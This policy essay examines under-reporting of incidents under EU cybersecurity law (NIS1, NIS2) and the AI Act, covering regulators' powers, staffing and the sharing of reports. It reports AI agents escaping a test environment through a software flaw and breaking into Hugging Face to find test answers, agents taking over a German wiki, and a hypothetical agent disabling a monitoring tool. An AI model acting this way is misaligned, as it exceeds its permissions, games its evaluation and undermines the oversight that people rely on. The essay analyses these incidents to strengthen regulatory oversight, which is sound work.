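Confusion can also keep a company from reporting. In the same survey, 54% of digital companies (seven of 13) did not find it easy to work out that the regulations applied to them. The sample is small, but the figure probably understates the problem, because companies that did not know they were covered were unlikely to be on the regulator's mailing list. The rules described operators of essential services more directly, and 85% of those operators found it straightforward to work out that they were covered. Across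 the EU, 41.3% of respondents to the European Commission's 2020 consultation agreed that most companies understood well which incidents they had to report.

Operators also have little reason, apart from the law, to report quickly or frankly if they never hear what came of their earlier reports. Operators told the European Commission that national authorities and CSIRTs often did not understand their line of business and gave too little support for sharing information. Many relied on commercial security firms for early warnings instead. When the Commission asked 49 operators whether NIS1 had improved the exchange of information between countries, 20 did not know.

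### Testing the remedies

NIS2 addresses the fear of liability in Article 23(1), under which the "mere act of notification" does not increase an organisation's liability. This protection doesn't cover what the report reveals. Suppose a hospital reports an attack and admits that it left a known flaw unrepaired for four months. The regulator can't penalise the hospital for reporting, but it can still penalise the neglect, and patients whose records the attackers stole can still sue.

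The rule that notification does not increase liability also predates NIS2. It was already in Article 14(3) of NIS1, and authorities still received few reports. High thresholds would have kept the numbers down in any case, so the low numbers don't prove the rule useless. But there is no sign that it was enough to change companies' behaviour.

A stronger version would bar regulators from using a report as evidence against the company that filed it. The hospital's lawyers would then have less reason to remove the admission, and other hospitals could learn from it sooner. But a negligent company could escape the consequences by confessing everything on the first day. Legislators could limit this by protecting only the report, so the regulator could still prove the same neglect from maintenance records or an inspection. This would remove some of the legal risk of reporting, though a company would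 still be telling the regulator where to look for evidence.

Voluntary reporting mainly covers incidents like the one at company A. Article 30 of NIS2 lets organisations report near misses, cyber threats and incidents below the threshold, and organisations outside the directive may report too. A voluntary report must not create obligations that the organisation would not otherwise have had. But authorities may deal with mandatory reports first, so organisations that report voluntarily may wait longer for help.

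The record of voluntary reporting is mixed. Under NIS1, only a few member states encouraged it, including Austria, Lithuania and Slovakia, and the Commission listed weak voluntary schemes among the directive's shortcomings. The calls to Britain's NCSC are more encouraging. Companies had no legal duty to make them, but the NCSC could help. Voluntary reports are useful for warnings but a poor basis for statistics, because their number depends on how much companies trust the recipient as well as on how many incidents occur.

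The planned British reform would bring these two routes closer together by streamlining reports to regulators and the NCSC. That should give regulators more information. But if companies assume that everything they tell the NCSC will reach a regulator, some may call it less often, or later. The government should track the number of voluntary calls after the change.

Confidentiality limits the reputational damage from reporting, as long as the report isn't disclosed. NIS2 lets an authority, after consulting the organisation, inform the public about a significant incident if people need to know in order to prevent or deal with one, or if disclosure is otherwise in the public interest. These exceptions are sensible, since patients should hear about a dangerous failure at their hospital, but they mean that no company can be sure its report will stay private. Confidentiality also makes under-reporting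 harder to measure. Outside monitors can't compare their list of incidents with a confidential one, so only the authority can do the capture-recapture calculation, and it may be reluctant to publish a result that makes its own system look bad.

Each of these remedies mainly lowers the cost of reporting. In the invented example, cutting that cost from €2 million to €1 million would reduce the break-even chance of exposure from 10% to 5%. If the company thinks its chance of exposure is 2%, it still expects to save money by keeping quiet. For incidents that are easy to hide, discovery also has to become more likely.

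### Reporting on one's own product

A hospital that reports ransomware is usually the victim of a crime, while an AI company that reports a serious incident is admitting that its own product caused harm. Customers may leave, and the injured party may demand compensation. The company therefore likely has more to lose by reporting than the hospital does, so the remedies for underreporting need to be stronger.

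The AI rules offer less protection than NIS2. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which helps to prevent lawyers from presenting it in court as a confession. But if a developer reports that its agent used a stolen password because a safeguard had been switched off, the AI Office can still investigate the safeguard. The Code is also voluntary, so it cannot determine how a national court treats evidence in a victim's claim for damages.

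Confidentiality has stronger formal protection. Article 55(3) of the AI Act protects the information providers supply under the Act's confidentiality rules, which cover trade secrets. This matters to companies whose training methods are very valuable. Confidentiality also contributes to the uncertainty about the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over, since the Commission has not disclosed even the date of the report.

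If this reasoning is right, AI companies will report very little that they are not clearly obliged to report. OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 does not quite fit. It filed a report with the AI Office although it was doubtful that the law required one, whether the report concerned the wiki or the intrusion at Hugging Face.

One explanation is that OpenAI took its commitments under the Code seriously and preferred to report too much rather than too little. Another is that it had little to gain from silence, because Hugging Face knew about the intrusion into its systems and outside researchers had found the activity on the wiki. The AI Office had also just gained the power to fine providers, so losing a dispute about the exact scope of the duty would be more expensive. Anthropic, which voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about its models' intrusions, was in a similar position because three outside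 organisations were involved.

Both explanations may be true, and there are too few cases to tell them apart. But if the second is right and companies mainly report incidents that others could reveal, the AI Office will hear about intrusions into other people's systems and much less about failures inside developers' own systems. Suppose an agent disables a monitoring tool on the developer's internal network, and an engineer shuts the agent down an hour later. The incident might be an important warning about the next model, but with no outside victim and no public trace, there is almost no chance that anyone outside the company will learn of it.

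The same pattern would make the estimate described earlier unreliable. Public databases of AI incidents could supply the second list, since some collect media reports and accept submissions from anyone. But they have almost no chance of finding an internal failure, so those incidents are like the 200 quiet ones in the invented table. Comparing the databases with the AI Office's files would therefore make reporting look better than it is.

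### Incidents that the provider misses

Even an honest provider can report only what it notices. Outside researchers found the wiki activity, which had gone on for two months. TNW points out that neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office's had caught it, and that a system that relies on the provider to notice incidents first is weak when the provider misses them.

The wiki also shows how the three causes can combine in one case. OpenAI apparently did not know for some time what its agents were doing. Its leadership then knew for weeks before the company publicly confirmed the incident, although it may have told the AI Office sooner. Throughout, it was unclear whether the activity met the reporting threshold.

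Automated monitoring also misses many problems in more ordinary settings. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the cases. These were production incidents in general, so the figure can't be applied directly to agents that break into other systems. The people who reported them may also have included the provider's own engineers. Still, the figure suggests that a provider that relies only on automated monitoring will miss many problems.

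Some harms are almost impossible for the provider to see. If a recruitment tool rejects women slightly too often at 300 different employers, each employer sees only its own applicants, and the applicants see only their own rejections. The developer may never learn who got the jobs. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that detecting such diffuse harms can depend entirely on reports from the people affected. They also note that relevant signals may be spread across cloud companies, developers who build on the model and businesses that use the final product, none of which can see everything.

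Better monitoring by providers would help, but it would reduce users' privacy. To spot an agent that misbehaves across many sessions, a company may need to keep detailed logs of what people ask and what the agent does. Those logs can contain medical questions or business secrets. Even if the company removes names, somebody may be able to work out whom a record describes. Catching rare incidents justifies only so much surveillance of ordinary users, which makes tips from outsiders more valuable.

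### Channels for insiders and outsiders

The AI Office has set up three channels through which people other than the provider can raise concerns. The European Commission described them in August 2026, when enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began:

| Channel | Who can use it | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Tool | People who work with providers of AI systems or general-purpose models | Possible violations of the AI Act |
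| Complaint Tool | Any person or organisation | Alleged infringements by providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises |
| Channel for downstream providers | Companies that build AI systems on general-purpose models | Alleged infringements by the providers of those models |

The AI Office has promised to treat the information confidentially.

The Whistleblower Tool is probably the most important of these, because employees are often the only witnesses to an internal failure. It also makes staying silent riskier for a company. If 30 people know about an incident and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 26%, well above the 10% break-even point in the earlier example. These numbers are invented too, and colleagues in a real company influence each other, but an incident that many people know about is still risky to conceal.

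Employees who could report an incident have reasons to hesitate. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection rules to people who report breaches of the Act, and secure software can hide a whistleblower's identity. Neither helps much if only four engineers knew about the incident, because the company may be able to work out who reported it once the AI Office starts asking questions. An employee would also have to believe that the company had broken the law. If the event was a near miss, or if the model was unreleased and perhaps outside the Act, a careful employee might conclude there was nothing to report.

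Outsiders face a similar difficulty. The researchers who found the wiki had seen AI agents behave strangely, which is not in itself evidence that a provider had infringed the AI Act. To use the Complaint Tool, they would have had to work out which company ran the agents and allege that it had broken a rule. They could perhaps have argued that OpenAI had failed to control the risks of its models. But a security researcher who notices odd traffic and does not know whose agent is behind it needs somewhere to send a simple description of what happened.

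The AI Office could fix this at little cost with a form that lets people report suspected incidents without identifying the provider or naming a violation. Staff could then ask the likely companies whether the agent was theirs. Many reports would be mistaken or trivial, so the office would need people to sort them and should not treat a tip as proof. But a wiki full of messages between agents is easy to verify, and an early inquiry might have alerted OpenAI before two months had passed.

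Such a form would also produce the second list that measurement requires. Each year the AI Office could publish how many confirmed incidents it first heard about from the provider, how many from someone else, and how many from both. With so few providers, the totals would be small and any estimate based on them would be very uncertain. But if outsiders had found most of the known incidents first, the AI Office would have good reason to doubt that a year with few reports had been safe.

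## What regulators can do with the reports

A report is only useful if someone at the authority reads it and acts on it. The AI Office has a small staff, but this should be less of a worry because it supervises far fewer companies than the NIS1 authorities did. However, most NIS1 authorities received few reports and still made little use of their powers, so the AI Office may not act on reports even if it has few to handle.

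### After a report arrives

Suppose a hospital sends its CSIRT an early warning at 2:00 on a Sunday morning. Dealing with it fully can take five steps, and each needs different people:

| Step | What the authorities do | Who they need |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Decide whether the report needs action that night and whether it resembles other reports | Duty officers at all hours |
| Help | Find the intruder, close the way in and restore the systems | Technicians with experience of live attacks |
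| Follow-up questions | Ask why the attack succeeded and what the hospital has changed | People who know both hospital computing and the law |
| Inspection | Compare the hospital's answers with its actual systems | Security auditors |
| Penalty | Prove a breach of the law and defend the decision on appeal | Investigators and lawyers |

Staffing triage around the clock with one duty officer at a time takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time employees after allowing for holidays and illness. A small country needs them as much as a large one does.

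The later steps are easier to put off. NIS2 sets a target time for initial feedback but no deadline for an inspection. The hospital will complain if it gets no help but probably won't object to a skipped inspection. An understaffed authority will therefore tend to drop inspections first, leaving it with no good way to check whether the reports are accurate.

### What authorities did under NIS1

The European Commission reported that governments had identified 15,676 operators of essential services by 2020, 10,897 of them in Finland. Finland had 70% of the operators but only about 1% of the EU's population, so the total mostly reflects how Finland chose to identify them. The other 26 member states had 4,779 between them, an average of about 180 each.

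No plausible team could regularly inspect 10,897 operators, but ten inspectors who each completed ten inspections a year could reach 180 in under two years.

Reports were also few. In the 2019 round of annual summaries, one government listed 266 reports, six listed one or none, and the rest listed between two and 31. Some of the national counts given earlier are higher, but many countries received fewer than three mandatory reports a month, so their regulators should have had time to follow up on each one.

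The evaluation found that few authorities systematically checked whether operators complied, and that in-depth checks of security measures were limited. NIS1 let authorities demand evidence and issue binding instructions, but it set no standard for how often they should use these powers.

Supervision of digital companies was weaker still. Most authorities didn't know the names of the cloud services, marketplaces and search engines they were supposed to supervise. A company from outside the EU had to appoint a representative in a member state, but the directive did not require it to tell that state's authority. Since supervisors could act against digital companies only after receiving evidence of a breach, most of these companies were never checked.

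This is partly a matter of money, since some authorities told the European Commission that they could not match market salaries for cybersecurity specialists, who can work anywhere in Europe. In 2018, when governments were still putting NIS1 into effect, an international index scored member states' cybersecurity capacity between 31 and 83 out of 100. The Commission saw major progress on its later visits but still found wide differences in how well authorities handled incidents and supervised companies.

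Penalties were too low to make up for the lack of checks. Maximum fines ranged from about €1,400 in one country to €5 million in another, while some countries used a percentage of turnover instead. The median maximum was about €100,000. If filing a report would cost a company €2 million, as in the invented example above, even a guaranteed fine of €100,000 would not persuade it to file.

The Commission did not know of any penalty against an organisation, although it knew of cases in which national law would have allowed one.

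This leniency looks more like the result of a lack of staff and confidence than a strategy. Leniency can be reasonable, because a new regulator that fines the first companies to report will probably receive fewer reports. But it makes sense only if the authority gets candid information in return, and these authorities received few reports and seldom checked them.

### What NIS2 changed

NIS2 divides supervision into two tiers. Authorities can inspect essential entities at any time, using random checks, regular audits and security scans (Article 32). They can act against important entities only when they have evidence or an indication of non-compliance (Article 33).

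The two tiers are a response to the number of organisations covered. If that number grows seven- to 40-fold, as the earlier estimates suggest, an authority that oversees 180 operators will oversee between 1,260 and 7,200. The same ten inspectors would need 13 to 72 years to visit them all. Limiting routine checks to essential entities makes inspection feasible, at least in countries that also hire more inspectors.

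The drawback is that important entities now get roughly the treatment that failed for digital companies under NIS1. NIS2 fixes one cause of that failure by requiring governments to keep lists of the organisations they supervise. But authorities still wait for evidence before they act, and for many important entities the first evidence may be their own incident report, which gives them a good reason not to report.

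Fines are much higher under NIS2 than under NIS1. Article 34 requires governments to set maximum fines of at least the higher of €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for essential entities, and the higher of €7 million or 1.4% for important ones. The €7 million figure is 70 times the median maximum under NIS1. NIS2 also classes failure to report a significant incident as a serious infringement, so a company can't dismiss it as a paperwork error.

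It is too early to judge whether authorities will use these powers, which depend on national laws. In May 2025 the Commission sent 19 governments a reasoned opinion, the last formal step before it can take them to court, for failing to report that they had fully transposed NIS2. Germany's law took effect only in December 2025. Many authorities have therefore had the powers for about a year, and there is hardly any public information on how many inspectors they have hired or how many companies they have fined for failing to report.

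### The AI Office's powers and staff

The AI Office starts with stronger legal tools than most NIS1 authorities had. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers over providers of general-purpose models, which are designed to escalate and are backed by fines.

When a developer's agent leaves its test environment and enters a hospital's patient-record system, as in the earlier example, the AI Office can use Article 91 of the AI Act to demand documents and information, such as the results of the developer's safety tests. If those are not enough, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself, with access through a technical interface or to the source code. Article 93 lets it require the developer to reduce the risk and, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

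The developer can also offer commitments, for example to rebuild its test environment. The Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Binding commitments may be the most useful tool for incidents, because they can produce a repair without years of litigation. They work only if they are specific enough for someone to check, and Christoph warns that vague assurances would show companies that the office wants to avoid confrontation.

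The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 applies the same limit to breaking the rules and to withholding information, and TNW reports that it also covers incomplete information. Christoph gives a limit of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information, but those figures match Article 99, which covers misleading answers to national authorities. The equal limit matters for incident reports because, if the fine for withholding were lower, a company that had broken the rules might find it cheaper to hide the evidence than to hand it over.

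| Supervised companies | When the authority can check | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| NIS1, essential operators | At any time | Set nationally, median about €100,000 |
| NIS1, digital companies | After evidence of a breach | Set nationally |
| NIS2, essential entities | At any time | At least €10 million or 2% of turnover |
| NIS2, important entities | After evidence or an indication of a breach | At least €7 million or 1.4% of turnover |
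| AI Act, general-purpose models | Information on request; evaluation if that is insufficient or experts raise an alert | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

The AI Office has a small staff. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, from late July 2026, reports that 36 people work in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. This is a press figure, and other parts of the AI Office also work on the Act. But in May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the office's resources did not match its tasks. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that reached a similar conclusion and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

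The 2026 amendments also gave the office more duties, so it may have to examine both an escaped AI agent and a recruitment tool.

The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, advises the AI Office. The panel can issue a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, which is one of the grounds for an evaluation, and the office can appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

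Outside experts are only a partial solution. Christoph notes that the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models is even smaller than the office's own staff. Evaluators also need access to the models. The Next Web reports that before August, the office and its external evaluators struggled to get access to some of them, including Anthropic's Mythos. The office can now fine a provider that refuses access, and the Commission has promised a blueprint for how access should work.

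### From informal contact to planned investigations

The summer's intrusions came to light just before the AI Office could compel anyone to explain them. On 31 July, senior Commission officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). The Commission's powers would not begin for another two days, so it could do little more than make such statements. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained of the Hugging Face intrusion that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

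The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55, which contains the reporting duty. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It did not write to every provider, because it was already in close dialogue with some. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

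These questions are sensible but mostly concern general precautions. Virkkunen did not list incident reporting as a topic, even though two companies' models had just entered other organisations' systems.

Beyond the incident report that may have concerned the German wiki, the Commission remained "in close contact" with OpenAI in September, TNW reports. It was also in contact with the company about RubyGems and, according to Euractiv, was talking to several leading developers about planned changes to how they align and control their models.

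Informal contact of this kind can be quick and useful, but outsiders can't tell whether the office asked hard questions or accepted the first answer. The same could be said of the NIS1 authorities.

By October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the intrusions. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, as Constantin recounts. This is encouraging, because few NIS1 authorities seem to have gone beyond what companies chose to tell them.

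As of early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could begin in December or slip to January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission had asked for more detail on the breaches and on whether they affected any organisation based in the EU. The Commission itself will confirm only that it has sent requests and is assessing the replies.

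The Commission may open its first formal case about five months after gaining its powers, which is not especially slow. The closest comparison is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, whose duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. The Commission, with a larger and more experienced team, opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, that December and fined the company two years later. If the AI cases go at the same pace, a decision would come around the end of 2028, after developers had released several more generations of models.

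The legal basis is also uncertain, because the Act may not cover models still in testing. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could treat the intrusions as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If it does, the first big enforcement case after an AI incident may have little to do with whether the companies reported the incident properly.

### Does a short list of companies solve the problem?

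The AI Office has some advantages over a NIS1 authority. It knows who the leading developers are. It is the single regulator for all of them, so a company can't benefit from settling in the country with the weakest supervision. Its staff can also get to know each company well.

The ratio of staff to companies is generous too. If 12 companies provide models with systemic risk and the unit has 36 people, it would have three for each company. A national authority overseeing 180 operators would need 540 people to match that ratio.

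This makes triage and follow-up questions fairly easy. Staff who already know how a developer runs its tests can quickly spot a gap in its account. Under the current threshold, the office's 36 people would receive only a few reports a month and should be able to read each one carefully. A broad duty to report near misses would change this.

The NIS1 record, however, gives little support to the wider claim that a small caseload makes a regulator effective. Many authorities had a manageable number of operators and fewer than three reports a month, yet rarely inspected anyone. They lacked specialists, money and clear expectations. The AI Office has to recruit in an even tighter market, competing with companies that can probably pay much more than a hospital or power company.

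Each AI case also takes far more work. An auditor who visits a hospital can check whether staff installed an update. To find out why an agent left its test environment, the office may have to rebuild that environment, run the model many times and understand training methods that the developer considers trade secrets. If this takes six specialists six months, and half of the unit's 36 people are free to do it, the unit could handle three investigations at a time.

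Three would not be enough during a cluster of incidents, even with only 12 companies to cover. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all entered outside organisations' systems during tests, and the cases became public within a few months of each other. Fully investigating them would have taken up the whole team, leaving nobody for the wiki or RubyGems incidents. More such clusters are likely, because developers use similar methods and release models with similar abilities at around the same time. The office therefore needs enough staff to handle these clusters, not just the workload of an average month.

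Having few companies to regulate also makes each dispute larger. Christoph calculates that 3% of Alphabet's turnover would exceed €9 billion. A company facing a fine near that size will hire excellent lawyers and appeal. The few specialists who investigated the case would then have to help defend it, perhaps for years, while new reports arrived.

Limited capacity is therefore a smaller problem for AI than for cybersecurity in reading reports and asking questions about them, but probably a larger one in establishing what went wrong. More staff would help, but the office doesn't have to do all the investigating itself. The EU rules don't require independent investigations, but GovAI recommends requiring them for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The voluntary investigations that followed the Hugging Face intrusion produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important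 questions open.

If the developer paid for such an investigation, the AI Office could reserve its own staff for checking the result. But a developer that also chose the investigator would be tempted to pick a friendly one and keep the questions narrow, so the AI Office should approve the investigator and set the questions. It could then use its own powers where the answers were weak.

GovAI also recommends requiring developers to plan how they will fix a failure, and having someone check that they do. In its template, the AI Office already asks what the developer intends to do, but checking that the fix worked is harder. If the developer of the escaped agent says it has rebuilt its test environment, the office should ask an outside team to try to get an agent out of the new one.

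All of this depends on evidence that developers may delete before investigators ask for it. If the Commission opens its cases in January, investigators will ask about intrusions that came to light six months earlier. GovAI wants the rules to specify which data developers must preserve. That may be the most urgent change for a regulator with 36 specialists and a queue of cases, because it can hire investigators later, but they won't be able to examine logs that have already been deleted.

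## Who learns from the reports

An investigation can show a regulator why an attack succeeded, but this helps other potential targets only if someone shares the findings with them. EU cybersecurity law has an elaborate system for this, with two European bodies and a shared database. The public mostly gets totals from it, and these are less informative than they look. The AI Act sets up very little for sharing lessons from incidents.

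### How a report travels

Suppose attackers break into an Austrian hospital's network through a flaw in remote-access software that hospitals in Slovakia also use. The Austrian hospital tells its national CSIRT how the attackers got in. That information can help the Slovak hospitals only if someone shares it with Slovakia.

NIS1 required the Austrian authorities to inform another member state only if the incident had a significant impact on essential services there. The Slovak hospitals were at risk but not yet affected, so the authorities had no duty to warn them. Austria also sent the Cooperation Group, where governments discuss cybersecurity policy, a summary of the number and type of incidents, without names. It sent this only once a year, which is far too late for a warning.

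That left the CSIRTs network, through which national technicians share information about current threats and cooperate on specific incidents, according to the European Commission's *NIS Cooperation Group*. The Austrian CSIRT could send its Slovak colleagues the technical details within an hour, but it could also keep them to itself. In its 2020 impact assessment, the European Commission described the exchange of information between governments as "mainly on a voluntary basis". Some governments had been reluctant to take part because they considered the subject sensitive for national security and didn't trust each other. The formal duty to inform other states can't have added much, because many governments had hardly any reports to pass on, too few for anyone to form an EU-wide picture.

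NIS2 makes the exchange more regular. Authorities must inform other affected states and ENISA without undue delay where appropriate, particularly when an incident concerns two or more countries. Article 23 also requires each country's single point of contact to send ENISA a summary every three months (European Union, 2022). ENISA must share its findings with the Cooperation Group and the CSIRTs network every six months.

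| Recipient under NIS2 | What it receives | What the sender removes | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| National CSIRT or authority | The organisation's full report | Nothing | After each significant incident |
| Other affected states | The same type of information, or the report itself if the national authority asks for it to be forwarded | Details that would harm the organisation's security or commercial interests | Case by case |
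| CSIRTs network | Technical information that members choose to share | Whatever the sender prefers to withhold | At any time |
| ENISA | Totals for incidents, threats and near misses | Names and individual cases | Every three months |
| Cooperation Group and CSIRTs network | ENISA's findings | Names and individual cases | Every six months |
| The public | EU-wide totals, and single incidents if people need to know | Usually names and countries | Mostly yearly or quarterly |

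The Slovak hospitals still depend mainly on the CSIRTs network for warnings. NIS2 allows the Austrian authorities to warn a country that is only at risk, but doesn't clearly require them to. ENISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) describes a busy network, with round-the-clock cooperation, three plenary meetings and direct contact with software companies about specific flaws. It measures the network's success by how much members use the shared platforms and how many joint sessions they hold. Neither measure shows whether a warning from Austria would reach Slovakia before an attack.

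Governments have become more willing to contribute to ENISA's joint assessments of cyber threats. In 2025, 24 member states supplied information, 13 more than the year before. But they rated the usefulness of ENISA's threat reports at only 3.5 out of 5 on average. ENISA aims for 80% of them to give a score above 4.

### What the published totals show

ENISA publishes anonymised figures through an online system called CIRAS, and the Cooperation Group publishes an annual summary of incidents. The group's data for 2024 cover 1,276 incidents, 18% more than in 2023, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *Rise in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Risks Across EU Requires Strategic Oversight* (2025). System failures caused 51% of the incidents, malicious actions 37% and human error 11%.

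Alvarez & Marsal, a consultancy that advises companies on cyber risk, takes the increase as a sign that threats are intensifying. That may be true, but the total could also have risen because organisations reported a larger share of their incidents.

The consultancy also reports a 69% increase since 2020, which implies a total of about 755 incidents in 2020. France and Belgium each counted thousands of reports that year, so the EU total is not the sum of the figures that national authorities publish. It probably uses a narrower definition, but a reader who sees only the headline figure can't tell this.

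The Czech figures raise a similar problem. NÚKIB, the national cybersecurity authority, recorded 268 incidents in 2024, six more than in 2023. If the EU total counted incidents in the same way, the Czech Republic would account for 21% of them with about 2% of the EU's population. NÚKIB does publish a monthly summary, which shows that an authority can tell the public about trends much sooner than the annual EU reports do.

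The exact technical cause was unknown in more than 70% of the 2024 cases, or around 900 incidents, so other organisations could not learn from these reports what to repair. The final reports that NIS2 requires should reduce this share, because they must give the likely root cause.

### An Austrian critique

Otmar Lendl of CERT.at, Austria's national CSIRT, saw ENISA present its statistics at a meeting of the CSIRTs network. In CERT.at's *Incident Reporting* (February 2026), Lendl argues that the figures are not "fit for decision making".

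CIRAS seems to combine reports made under different laws. For the first eight years, its timeline contains only incidents in a sector labelled "other", and Lendl believes telecoms companies reported these under a separate law. Reports under NIS1 first appear in 2020. An increase over the whole period therefore comes partly from the addition of new laws.

This problem could get worse. ENISA has published the last of its separate reports on telecoms and on trust services, such as issuing electronic signatures. Its *Annual Report* (2025) on trust services covers breaches in 21 EU countries and three others. NIS2, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), amended the laws on both sectors and took over their reporting duties. Unless ENISA labels these sectors clearly, adding them to the NIS2 figures will look like a surge in incidents.

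NIS2 also took effect at different times in different countries, which makes the EU figures harder to interpret. Austria's law was due to take effect later in 2026, and Lendl wanted to know how many more reports to expect. Lendl could not tell from the EU timeline, because each country's reports jumped at a different time and the total spread those jumps over more than two years. Lendl suggests a chart that counts months from the day NIS2 took effect in each country. It could show each country as a thin, unlabelled line and the EU as a whole as a thick one. The chart would be easy to produce, and any authority about to hire duty officers could use it.

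Lendl's most serious objection is that ENISA's presentation did not explain a sudden change in the causes of incidents. For years, system failures far outnumbered malicious actions in both the EU and Austrian figures, but in 2025 malicious actions overtook them in the EU figures. Lendl compares this to hospital statistics in which accidents had always been the main cause of emergency treatment until, one year, violence accounted for half the cases. Anyone who announced that without an explanation would face hard questions.

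A change in who reports could produce such a jump with no increase in attacks. Lendl notes that malicious causes are much more common in Austria's voluntary reports than in its mandatory ones. As an invented example, suppose 30% of mandatory reports and 80% of voluntary reports concern attacks. With 1,000 mandatory and 100 voluntary reports, attacks make up 35% of the total. If the number of voluntary reports rises to 1,000 and nothing else changes, the share becomes 55%.

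The wider reporting threshold under NIS2 may have had a similar effect, because the break-ins it added are nearly always malicious, while many disruptions come from faulty equipment or software. The change in the law therefore probably explains part of the jump in 2025. ENISA could test this by publishing the causes separately for significant incidents and other reports, as Lendl proposes.

The remaining objection is that member states differ in what they report. A colleague from a mid-sized country told Lendl that it receives even fewer reports than Austria. Meanwhile, a small country with a very low threshold could drown out several large ones. Here is an example with three invented countries:

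| Country | Population | Reports, year 1 | Reports, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 million | 200 | 140 |
| B | 30 million | 100 | 70 |
| C | 2 million | 700 | 1,050 |
| Total | 92 million | 1,000 | 1,260 |

Reports fell by 30% in countries A and B, where 98% of the people live. But C persuaded its companies to report more of their minor outages, so the total rose by 26%. A newspaper would announce a sharp increase in incidents, but the number of reports per million people in the median country, which fell from 3.3 to 2.3, would give a better picture.

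Lendl wants ENISA to publish statistics of this kind, which would show how widely countries differ in reports per head, share of significant incidents, sectors and causes, without naming any country. Lendl's direct evidence about other countries is only anecdotal, but the very large differences between national counts under NIS1 support the argument.

ENISA can fix some of this. Article 23(9) lets it issue technical guidance on what the quarterly summaries contain, to make them easier to compare. In May 2026, the Cooperation Group also agreed on common reporting templates, which the European Commission's *NIS2 Cooperation Group adopts common templates for incident reporting* (2026) presents mainly as a way to reduce companies' paperwork. The templates will make the answers more comparable, but countries with different thresholds will still receive different kinds of report.

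Better data will matter more if ENISA becomes a hub for a shared view of cyber threats, as the Commission proposed in January 2026. *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (2026), from EuRepoC, a research project that tracks cyberattacks, warns that such a view is only as reliable as its assumptions. If the hub relies on totals that combine incidents reported under different laws and thresholds, it will mislead more people.

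### Where AI reports go

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers report incidents to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The article does not require the AI Office to forward these reports to other affected countries, summarise them for a network of technicians or publish yearly figures. A report of an AI incident therefore reaches a single European authority more directly than a report of a cyber incident does, but the AI Office might not share it any further.

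Article 78 restricts what that authority can disclose. Everyone involved in applying the Act must protect the confidential information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. The article also protects inspections and investigations, public and national security, and legal proceedings. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it for its original purpose.

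Article 78(4) preserves authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, so this article would not be to blame if the AI Office stayed silent. If a developer reported that its agent had escaped by exploiting a flaw in widely used test software, the AI Office could very likely warn other developers about the flaw without revealing how the company trains its models. But nothing in Article 55 requires the AI Office to issue such a warning or sets a deadline for one.

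Article 78(5) lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the United States should use this route, because the AI Office will receive information that matters for American public safety. This makes sense, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American companies.

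The route has limits, though. Article 78(5) refers to "regulatory authorities", so the UK's AI Security Institute, which Arnold and Llerena recommend as a source of expertise, might not qualify because it is a research body without regulatory powers. The exchange could also be one-sided, because some US state laws restrict what state agencies may share. And a company that knows EU regulators may share its report with US authorities has another reason to write it cautiously.

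### What outsiders learned in July 2026

The public learned about the Hugging Face intrusion from the companies involved. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. According to Arnold and Llerena, the models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get out of a closed test environment and had then broken into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

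These announcements were useful but left out much of what another developer would need. Arnold and Llerena list the open questions, including how secure the test environment was, what instructions and incentives the models had, how long OpenAI took to notice the breach, and whether there had been earlier warning signs. A developer running similar tests could use the answers to check its own safeguards. Employees of OpenAI and its competitors were among those who publicly asked such questions.

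The AI Office can demand the answers, but other developers have no right to see them. The Code of Practice also doesn't require a developer to inform the companies affected by an incident. Hugging Face, for example, detected the breach itself.

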